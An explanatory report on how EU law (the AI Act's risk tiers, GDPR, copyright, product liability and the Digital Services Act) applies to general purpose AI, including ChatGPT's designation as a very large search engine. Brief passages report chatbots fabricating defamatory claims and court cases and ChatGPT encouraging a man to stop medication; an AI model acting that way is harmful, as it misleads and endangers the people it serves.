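# How the EU AI Act's risk tiers apply to general purpose AI

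## General purpose AI and the 2021 proposal to regulate by intended purpose

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on AI, sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and sets stricter rules for the riskier tiers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, based the tiers in its 2021 draft on the use for which a company sells a system, so software for sorting job applications sits in a stricter tier than a spam filter. General purpose AI can do many tasks, including some its developer never planned for, so it has no single intended use. EU lawmakers later added a second set of rules for it, which sorts AI models by capability.

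### Models and systems

An early example of general purpose AI is GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in June 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a large mathematical function trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. This ability lets it do many tasks, such as finishing a letter from its opening or answering a question when given a few example questions and answers first.

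A model is the trained function by itself. An AI system is a usable product that combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and sometimes access to other software. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. A single model can be used in thousands of systems, many of them from companies that had no part in training it. ChatGPT is also a general-purpose AI system because it serves many purposes, while an exam-marking tool that runs on the same model serves only one. The 2021 proposal had no separate category for models, but the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model, using a definition that lawmakers settled in the compromise of December 2023.

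Developers often cannot list everything a model can do. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model that could play chess badly although nobody had deliberately trained it to. Its training text probably included chess games. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers made a language model reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American authorities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

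Suppose three businesses use the same language model. An advertising agency uses it to write advertisements for running shoes. A software firm uses it to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A third company sells universities a tool that uses the model to grade exams.

### How the EU makes a regulation

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. Only the Commission can propose one, as Arda (2024) explains in *Taxonomy to Regulation*. Two other institutions then amend and adopt it with equal power: the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens. Each works out its own position, which the Council calls a general approach. If they still disagree after two readings, a conciliation committee tries to write a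 joint version. At any stage, representatives of the three institutions can also seek a compromise in informal meetings called trilogues. The Council and the Parliament must then both approve any compromise. The 2021 proposal was therefore a first draft, and by June 2023 the Council and the Parliament each had a rival version.

### The April 2021 proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for an *AI Act* on 21 April 2021. It had outlined the approach in a White Paper in February 2020 and received 1,215 comments in a public consultation. Most respondents favoured rules graded by risk over blanket regulation of all AI, according to the proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum*. The Commission had compared designs ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest,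 partly to keep compliance costs down.

The 2021 proposal took the idea of regulating by intended purpose from EU product safety law. That law requires a manufacturer to check a product against safety requirements before selling it, keep records of the check and, for many kinds of product, attach the CE mark found on toys and phone chargers. The requirements can depend on what the product is for. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that drain or reinforce the ground, which must meet one European standard when sold for roads (EN 15382) and another when sold for dams (EN 13361). They find the same idea in consumer law, citing a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because the animal was two centimetres too tall for the competitions it was meant to enter.

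The Commission proposed to classify AI systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation", as it wrote in the memorandum. The web page announcing the text, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The Commission wanted to ban practices with unacceptable risk outright. Its list was short:

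- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- systems that exploit the age or disability of a vulnerable group to the same effect;
- social scoring by public authorities, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
- police use of live facial recognition and other real-time remote identification in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child or the prevention of a terrorist attack.

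Except for the police rule, which covered only use, these bans applied to both selling and using a system. An organisation could therefore break a ban by using a product that its seller intended for a different purpose.

A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applied to AI that was a safety component of a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or was such a product itself, if product law already required an outside body to approve the product before sale. The second applied to AI intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Most entries concerned systems that help someone decide about another person's rights or prospects, for example by scoring creditworthiness or assessing an asylum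 application.

Most high-risk duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The provider had to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and use training and test data that were relevant, representative, and "free of errors and complete". It also had to write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging, reach a suitable level of accuracy and security, and design the system so that people could oversee it and, where appropriate, stop it. Before placing the system on the market (making it available in the EU for the first time), the provider had to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system met all these requirements. The provider would do this check itself for nearly everything in Annex III. The Commission reserved outside assessment for remote biometric identification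 because, it said, professional certifiers had little experience with the other systems. After the sale, the provider had to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

The 2021 proposal placed lighter duties on professional users of high-risk systems (called "deployers" in the final Act). They had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they controlled. If a risk appeared, they had to suspend use and tell the provider or distributor.

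Below the high-risk tier, the proposal set transparency duties. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot or when a system was being used to detect their emotions, and anyone who published a deepfake had to label it. The Commission presented these duties as the limited-risk tier, although they also applied to systems classed as high-risk for other reasons. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) count only three risk levels in the final Act, partly because legal scholars have argued that limited risk is not a distinct level.

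Everything else was minimal risk and carried no new duties. In its summary of the proposal, the news site EUbusiness put the vast majority of AI systems in this tier, including spam filters and AI in video games.

### How intended purpose fixes the tier and the responsible company

The Commission defined intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the particular context and conditions of that use. An authority would determine this from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The definition therefore depends on the provider's account of its product, regardless of how customers actually use it.

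Take the firm with the hiring tool.

1. The firm sells the tool under its own brand. That makes it the provider of the tool, even though another company trained the model inside. In the vocabulary of the later debate it is a downstream provider.
2. Its brochure and manual describe a product for ranking job applicants. That is the intended purpose.
3. Annex III lists systems for recruitment and mentions the screening of applications by name, so the tool is high-risk.
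4. The provider's duties attach to the firm, and the same purpose determines their content. The firm must test how well the tool ranks applicants, against thresholds suited to hiring, with data that represent the people likely to apply. Its tests need not go beyond that purpose.
5. An employer that buys the tool is the deployer and owes the lighter duties.

The exam-grading tool reaches the same tier through the entry on education, which covers systems for assessing students, and the company that sells it is responsible for it. The shoe advertisements fall under no entry in Annex III. Because they are text, the duty to label fake images, audio and video does not apply either, so the agency is in the minimal tier. If it switched to advertising job vacancies, it would use the same model to write similar copy, but a system intended for that purpose would be high-risk because Annex III lists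 advertising vacancies as part of recruitment.

Responsibility could also move from one company to another. Under Article 28 of the proposal, anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system, or substantially modified it, replaced the original provider and took on the full set of provider duties. A bank that bought the hiring tool and adapted it to judge loan applicants would therefore become its provider. Intended purpose remains central under the final Act. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch reports in *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* that draft guidelines still make it the only deciding factor for Annex III.

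### What the 2021 text left open

The steps above start from the purpose a provider names, but the company that trained the model does not need to name one. If it offered a chatbot running on the model and described it as an assistant for writing and answering questions, that description would match nothing in Annex III. The company would have to tell people that they were talking to a machine, and it would have very few other obligations. The Council of the EU drew the same conclusion in a November 2021 draft, which treated general purpose systems as having no intended purpose and applied none of the Act's requirements to them.

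Neither the proposal's duty to plan for misuse nor the Commission's power to extend Annex III closed this gap. A chatbot company can foresee that some employers will paste job applications into its product. But the duty to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" was part of the risk management process for high-risk systems, so it applied only once a system was in that tier. The Commission could extend Annex III without a new law from the Parliament and the Council, but only within the eight existing areas and only for systems whose providers intended them for those areas, so a product with no stated purpose stayed outside the tier however widely people used it and however much harm they did with it.

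The employer's role in that scenario was also unclear. Article 28 covered a change of intended purpose only where the system was already high-risk, so it did not cover recruiters who turned a general chatbot into a screening tool, even though that seems like such a change. The deployer's duties also applied only to high-risk systems. A regulator might have argued that the employer had become a provider by putting a new high-risk system into service under its own name, but the proposal did not make clear whether this included someone who simply types into a chatbot. An applicant whom the chatbot ranked last might therefore have had no company to hold to the Act's requirements, unlike an applicant ranked by the specialised tool.

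The downstream provider carried every duty but lacked the information to meet some of them. The firm with the hiring tool can write instructions, keep logs, design the product so that a recruiter reviews each ranking, and test the tool for bias on sample applications. It cannot tell whether the data behind the model are representative of the applicants, because the model's developer holds those data. It can describe the model's design and training in its technical documentation only if the developer shares the details. In recital 60 of the proposal, the Commission wrote that suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers. But recitals explain the articles of a law and create no duties of their own, and the proposal's chapter on obligations contained no matching duty for these suppliers.

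Moving the duties to the model's developer would not have easily solved the problem. Boine and Rolnick argue that a developer of general purpose AI could not have complied even if it had wanted to. The proposal required risk reduction through "adequate design and development", which assumes that the developer knows the system's purpose before building it. The appropriate data and level of accuracy also depend on the setting. A model's results on French nursing applicants, for example, are a poor guide to its accuracy on Polish exam scripts. A geotextile maker can learn one standard for roads and another for dams, but a general model has too many possible uses for its developer to prepare for each, and training it separately for each would defeat the point of a general model.

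They expected an organisation that wanted to use a general system for a high-risk purpose to do one of three things. It might ignore the law. It might give up on the idea, either because compliance was too much trouble or because the developer's terms forbade it. Or it might adapt the system properly, which would mean obtaining information about the training data and in most cases training the model further. They thought this last outcome unlikely, since many high-risk uses belong to schools, courts and local emergency services with small budgets. That is convincing for a school working alone. A company that sells grading software to hundreds of universities can spread the cost of testing and further training among them, but it still depends on the developer for information about the model.

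### Was it an oversight?

Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, trace the problem to the kind of AI the drafters had in mind. In 2018 the Commission had defined AI as systems that act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals. By April 2021 the definition had become "software" that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". By their account, public debate had come to focus on statistical tools between these dates. COMPAS, which calculates its scores from five or six facts about a defendant, had become notorious after ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had matched people's Facebook likes to their personality traits. Biased prediction of reoffending was one of the few concrete harms the Commission described in its White Paper.

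Regulating by intended purpose suits software with a single use, such as a program that scores defendants. Its seller can state that purpose and test the program for it. The harm falls mainly on the person scored, and much of it may come from faulty data. Boine and Rolnick criticize the drafters for generalizing from such software to all AI, assuming that risk depends only on the setting, that harm is individual, and that it comes from the data. GPT-3 appeared four months after the White Paper and ten months before the proposal, but the Commission kept its approach. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices had narrowed the later ones.

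The dates support them. The public consultation closed on 14 June 2020, the month of GPT-3's release, so hardly any of the 1,215 contributions can have dealt with it. It is harder to establish what the drafters pictured, but parts of the proposal suggest they knew about more than statistical software. Its definition of AI covers systems that generate "content" and includes deep learning among the techniques, it sets rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and recital 60 mentions pre-trained models. A more cautious reading is that the drafters saw a pre-trained model as a component, like an engine supplied to a car maker, and expected the maker of the finished product to be responsible for all of it. The gap would still exist, but it would be the result of a decision about where to regulate.

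Regulating uses made sense because the harm a model does often depends on where it is used. An advertising agency may lose a few sales if a model writes a clumsy sentence in a shoe advertisement, but the same model can keep someone from getting a job if it misreads their application. If the high-risk duties had applied to the model in every use, the agency would have paid, through the model's price, part of the cost of bias tests on job applications that it never handles. The Commission argued in the memorandum that burdens should arise only where a system is likely to pose high risks.

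Gasiola and colleagues use the final Act to explain the logic in two steps. Lawmakers first weigh the harm a system could do to people's rights, health and safety against the purpose it serves. They then weigh how much a rule would reduce that risk against the burden it would place on companies and authorities. They leave minimal-risk systems unregulated because the burden would outweigh the reduction in risk. The paper's clearest example of the first step is software that infers emotions. The final Act bans it in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, when it counts as a high-risk system. The technology and the intrusion are the same in both cases, so the difference in treatment depends only on the purpose.

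This reasoning works best for harms that come from a decision about a person, the subject of most of Annex III. Boine and Rolnick list other harms that don't require anyone to deploy the system in one of the annex's eight areas. ChatGPT generated a false accusation of embezzlement against an American radio host, and lawyers submitted briefs citing court cases that a chatbot had invented.

They also describe researchers who took a model for discovering medicines, reversed its treatment of toxicity, and obtained 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The example is odd for a paper about general purpose AI, because drug discovery is a very specific purpose. If anything, it broadens the objection, because a provider can honestly state a narrow purpose and still release a model that others can use for a very dangerous one. Drug discovery was not an Annex III use in 2021, and the Commission could not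 have used its power to extend the list to add it, because it belonged to none of the eight areas.

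## Why earlier EU digital law did not reach these systems

Several other EU laws applied to companies such as OpenAI, but they did not fill the gaps in the 2021 proposal. Data protection law covers personal information in a model's training data, copyright law covers works that a developer copies, and product liability law covers some injuries that products cause. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, was written for companies that carry or store what other people write. That made it an imperfect fit for chatbots, which generate their own text, though it looked like the closest match for those with millions of users.

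### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for using such data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must also explain what it does with the data, keep them accurate, and correct or erase them on request. These rules apply when a developer collects web pages that mention people or stores what users type, and when its chatbot makes statements about someone.

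Italy's data protection authority was the first to use its GDPR powers against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority accused the company of collecting users' data unlawfully and of failing to keep minors away from inappropriate material, as Kikuchi reports in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024). OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks and restored access after making changes.

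The duty of accuracy has been harder to apply. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. Engineers cannot edit a person's entry in the model, because it has no such entry and what it learned is spread across billions of numbers. The company can filter answers that mention a name, but that also hides true statements about the person.

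The legal basis for training on personal data was also uncertain. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that a developer could rely on legitimate interest if it needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The board added that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to the model itself.

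The GDPR gives some protection to a job applicant whom a recruiter's chatbot ranks last. The recruiter is processing personal data whether or not the AI Act treats the chatbot as high-risk. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU applied that article to a credit score on which lenders relied heavily, and a ranking that a recruiter follows without much thought looks similar. But the applicant would have to find out what had happened, and the claim would be against the employer. The GDPR does not require the chatbot's maker to test it on job applications before selling it. The GDPR also does not cover a recipe for a nerve agent, which contains no personal data.

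### Copyright

Developers copy huge numbers of texts and images to train a model, and copying normally requires the owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access mine works for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can do this with a machine-readable instruction on its website.

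It is disputed whether these exceptions cover generative AI because, unlike a program that finds patterns in medical articles, a model that writes articles might compete with their authors. A regional court in Munich ruled on part of the question in November 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It held that the exception allows copying to analyse a work, but not a lasting copy inside the model.

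The copyright exceptions determine only when copying without permission is lawful. The AI Act later added copyright duties for model providers, but copyright law itself does not regulate how a model behaves. A developer that licensed all of its training data could comply with copyright law and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

### Product liability

The EU's product liability directive of 1985 makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if nobody was negligent. It was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software supplied online. It may also not cover dangerous advice from a chatbot, because the Court of Justice held in 2021 that similar advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers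 to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction.

A revised directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It covers medically recognised harm to mental health as well as physical injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so an injured person could probably claim against the company that trained the model as well as the one that built the product.

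The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In the first week of December 2026, the 1985 rules therefore still govern every chatbot in use. A person who loses a job offer because of a biased ranking cannot claim compensation even under the new rules, since they do not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether harmful advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or just bad information, like the advice in the horseradish case.

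In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims under national law, which can include discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to cover gaps in the AI Act.

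### The Digital Services Act and text that no user wrote

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates three kinds of intermediaries, companies that stand between the people who supply information and those who receive it. A "mere conduit" carries data, as an internet access provider does. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. A hosting service stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", as a web forum stores its members' posts.

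An intermediary is usually not liable for illegal material that its users supply. A host keeps this protection, known as a safe harbour, if it does not know about the material or removes it promptly once it does. In return, intermediaries have duties that grow with their role. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) explains that all intermediaries must provide a contact point and be transparent about moderation, and that hosts must also deal with reports of illegal content. Further rules on design and advertising apply to online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' material to the public. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large".

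Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a biography of a mayor, and it falsely states that the mayor was convicted of fraud. If a forum member had posted the same claim, the forum would be a host, and the mayor could report the post and get a decision. But here the user supplied only the question, and the chatbot generated the claim.

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer centred their analysis on this point in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argued that users request information from a model but can hardly be said to provide it, because the model produces the text. They also relied on a 2011 judgment about eBay, in which the Court of Justice held that a host can lose its protected status if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting users' offers. As Lorente and Gardhouse summarise the argument in *Between search and platform* (2026), a company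 whose model writes the content goes much further than that. Hacker and colleagues proposed extending the core of the DSA's moderation rules to these models, so that people could report illegal output and reports from specialist organisations could be handled first.

A second obstacle was that chats are private. To count as an online platform under the DSA, a service must disseminate information to the public, but a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, concludes that the DSA needs a new category for chatbots that does not depend on public dissemination.

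If the user posts the false biography on a social network, the DSA applies to the network. Unlike ChatGPT, the chatbot Grok was built into a social network, X. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) points out that the Commission could act against X for spreading illegal content that Grok had generated, but not necessarily against Grok itself.

### How ChatGPT became a very large search engine

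The gap narrowed in October 2024, when OpenAI launched a feature that lets ChatGPT search the web and link to its sources. To count as a search engine under the DSA, a service must cover "in principle, all websites", but it can present results in any format, including a written answer. Recital 119 of the AI Act, adopted the same year, also describes a chatbot that searches the web as a possible search engine.

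In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months, far above the DSA's 45 million threshold. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine ten months later, on 31 August 2026, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. By then the declared figure had risen to 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the category had previously included only Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

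OpenAI must now do the following, according to PPC Land and to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*:

- assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, with a new assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give vetted researchers access to internal data;
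- offer at least one recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user;
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows, which began to appear in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026;
- report publicly twice a year.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "by January 2027" according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. These extra duties are therefore not yet enforceable at the start of December 2026. After the deadline, a breach can cost the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator, because the company's EU base is in Dublin.

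The duties fit the search function itself fairly well. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect OpenAI to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including whether its answers take readers away from news publishers. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate the same question about the AI summaries in Google Search.

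### Search engine, platform or both

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated it only as a search engine. Six months earlier, Lorente and Gardhouse of the think tank The Future Society had argued that ChatGPT was a search engine with some features of a platform, and that OpenAI should have to address the risks of both.

Their case for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is strong when it consults the web. The definition only requires access to all websites "in principle", so ChatGPT can meet it even though some publishers block its crawlers, and Google's index is incomplete too. They also apply the label to answers that ChatGPT gives from its training alone, arguing that a model serves the same purpose as an index because it compresses much of the internet into its parameters and retrieves facts from them.

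This second step is less convincing. The DSA's definition is about searching websites, and an answer generated from a model's parameters cannot be traced to any particular site. If answering questions on any subject were enough, an encyclopaedia on a disc would come close to being a search engine. The legal scholar Joan Barata raised a similar objection in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, warning that only some features of ChatGPT count as search "unless we completely denaturalize the notion". Lorente and Gardhouse do have a practical point about counting users, though. ChatGPT often runs searches automatically, so it is hard to divide its users into those who search and those who chat.

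On the platform side, they accept that a model's output is not hosted content and look instead at what users put in. OpenAI stores prompts so that people can return to old conversations, which they consider an implied request for storage. But private prompts do not reach the public, so storing them makes ChatGPT a host at most. A better example is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for others to find. A published custom GPT is user material, stored at the user's request and open to the public, so the definition of a platform fits. But OpenAI has not published how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so nobody can tell whether these GPTs pass the threshold on their own.

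The DSA also does not assign search engines to any of its three kinds of intermediary. The Council wanted a separate category for them, with the liability protection of caching services, but the final text did not include it. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines count as hosts. Lawmakers may equally have left the matter to the courts because they could not agree. The classification matters because the duty to handle reports of illegal content applies to hosts.

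The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) suggests that the Commission also avoided calling ChatGPT a platform because doing so would have shielded OpenAI from liability by implying that its output was someone else's content. That probably overstates the danger. The safe harbour protects a host from liability only for information that users provide, so a platform label based on custom GPTs would cover their authors' instructions and files but not the text the model generates. The Commission did not give this reason in its announcement either.

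### Two meanings of systemic risk

The designation puts OpenAI under two sets of duties on "systemic risk", a term the DSA and the AI Act use differently. Karathanasis's *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* explains that systemic risk under the AI Act comes from a model's capabilities and spreads through the products built on it, while under the DSA it arises at the level of the platform.

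| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the duties cover | A very large platform or search engine | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models |
| What brings them into play | 45 million average monthly EU users, then designation | Capability, for which training computation is the main proxy |
| Where the risk comes from | The design, functioning and use of the service | The model's advanced capabilities |
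| Typical concerns | Illegal content, elections, minors, mental well-being | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |

The AI Act's duties can apply to a model with very few users, while the DSA's can apply to a popular search engine even if its model is fairly weak.

In *Different risks, different rules?* (2026), which Uuk summarises, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface proposes making the DSA the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use, such as risks to elections, fundamental rights and minors. The AI Act would still be needed to cover how the model is built and trained, because the DSA does not regulate training or directly bind AI developers. With ChatGPT, one company both develops the model and runs the service. When a search engine uses another company's model, the search engine's operator is responsible for the service and the developer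 for the model.

Böswald thinks that a developer's AI Act paperwork can inform a DSA risk assessment but cannot replace it. Conversely, under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a model is part of a designated search engine or platform, compliance with the DSA's risk rules creates a presumption that the corresponding AI Act duties are met, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Biological weapons are a plausible example. Identifying such risks requires comparing the two assessments. Böswald thinks the main remaining gap is institutional, and she recommends that the Commission's DSA team and its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

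### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Critics of the designation say that neither law clearly covers emotional dependence on chatbots. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and asked the Commission how existing rules cover emotional dependency and addictive design. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the AI Act's guidance prioritizes "so-called existential risks" over fundamental rights. The Next Web, which reported both comments, concluded that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act and not clearly a search risk under the DSA.

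Much of the evidence that the harm exists comes from lawsuits and individual reports. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine have sued in California, and The Next Web connects their case with the use of chatbots for companionship. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a lawsuit alleging that the chatbot service Character.AI contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. They also cite a *New York Times* investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication.

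The DSA's list of risks includes negative effects on minors and on mental well-being, so it covers harm to a teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night for months. But if the teenager never asks it to look anything up, it is unclear whether those conversations belong to the search service that the Commission designated. Earlier decisions suggest they may not, since Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging, and WhatsApp's rests on its public Channels feature. However, OpenAI must assess risks from its search service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one.

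That reading seems reasonable, because search and chat share a model and an interface, and ChatGPT can switch between them mid-conversation. An assessment that stopped whenever ChatGPT answered without searching would make little sense. The Commission also said it could investigate "any related system" where applicable, but no court has tested how far that power extends. The Commission has already used the DSA against addictive design, issuing preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, and Leufer wants it to treat ChatGPT the same way.

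Even if a generous reading of the DSA treats ChatGPT as a search engine, the direct ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25 and the specific duty to protect minors in Article 28 would not cover it, because both apply only to online platforms. ChatGPT would still have to assess and reduce such risks in general terms.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, so The Next Web is too categorical about the Act. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people become attached to much weaker ones, so a provider could argue that dependence on a chatbot does not qualify. The Act's guidance lists large-scale manipulation, which is related, but a chatbot can foster dependence without any attempt to change users' beliefs.

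As critics say, no rule clearly obliges OpenAI to deal with dependence in ordinary conversation, but the Commission has a serious argument that the DSA does. Users of smaller services have less protection. A companion app with five million users that runs on another company's model and never searches the web is too small for the DSA's top tier, and the AI Act's duties on systemic risk fall on the model's supplier.

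## The Council's first attempts to add general purpose AI, 2021 to 2022

The Council of the EU proposed the first rules that named general purpose AI. Its presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the government holding it drafts the texts that the others discuss. In late 2021, Slovenia proposed leaving general purpose systems largely outside the Act. In the first half of 2022, France proposed including them. The Czech Republic also included them but left the details to the Commission, and the Council adopted that version as its general approach on 6 December 2022.

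### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

Slovenia circulated its draft on 29 November 2021. Under a new Article 52a, placing a general purpose system on the market did not by itself bring the system under the Act. The reason, according to a recital reproduced in the think tank Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

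The same article of the Council's text made other companies responsible. Anyone who built a general purpose system into a product with a high-risk purpose became that product's provider, and so did anyone who sold or used the system itself for such a purpose. A recruiter who turned a general chatbot into a screening tool would clearly have become a provider, which the 2021 proposal had left uncertain. But the model's developer would still have had no binding duty to help.

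France reversed the approach on 13 May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. Three days later, a Council progress report described the aim as "a fair distribution of responsibilities" between companies that supply general purpose systems and companies that build on them. Under the draft, a general purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to meet several of the high-risk requirements directly. These covered risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy and security. France left out logging and human oversight, perhaps because these depend on the design of the finished product. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies.

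France's draft defined the missing intended purpose of general purpose systems in one sentence, as their possible use as high-risk systems or components. The developer of the model inside the hiring tool would therefore have had to consider hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, asylum decisions and every other high-risk use the model could serve. Boine and Rolnick's objection that no developer can prepare for so many uses applies fully to this draft.

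The Czech presidency changed course again in its draft of 23 September 2022. Instead of applying the requirements directly to general purpose systems, the draft obliged the Commission to adapt them first. It also stopped larger companies from using the small-company exemption through their partner or linked firms. A further Council draft, dated 19 October, added the fines for providers of general purpose systems that the September draft had omitted by mistake.

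The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the ministers adopted the text six days later. The governments had therefore finished negotiating before ChatGPT was released and made general purpose AI famous.

### How the general approach worked

The final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept France's test of possible use, so Article 4b covered any general purpose system that could serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The article applied whether the developer supplied a finished product or a pre-trained model, and whether or not the customer would train the model further. The Act's bans and transparency duties applied in any case.

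Article 4b had three main parts:

- **Requirements for the system.** The article referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including the logging and human oversight that France had left out. The Commission would "specify and adapt" how they applied.
- **Duties of the provider.** The provider had to check conformity itself, register the system, attach the CE mark, correct faults, monitor the system after sale and keep the technical documentation for ten years. It did not need the formal quality management system that other high-risk providers had to run.
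- **Cooperation.** The provider had to give companies building high-risk systems the information they needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets.

The first two parts would take effect only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt it. It would have to take account of what was technically feasible, how the market and the technology were developing, and how companies in the supply chain depended on one another.

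The Council waited partly because the governments had not worked out, for example, what "representative" training data means for a model with so many possible uses. An implementing act is also easier to revise than a regulation. The procedure also served the governments' interests, because a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft and can block it, while the European Parliament has no such vote. In its covering note, the Council wrote that member states would "keep the final say".

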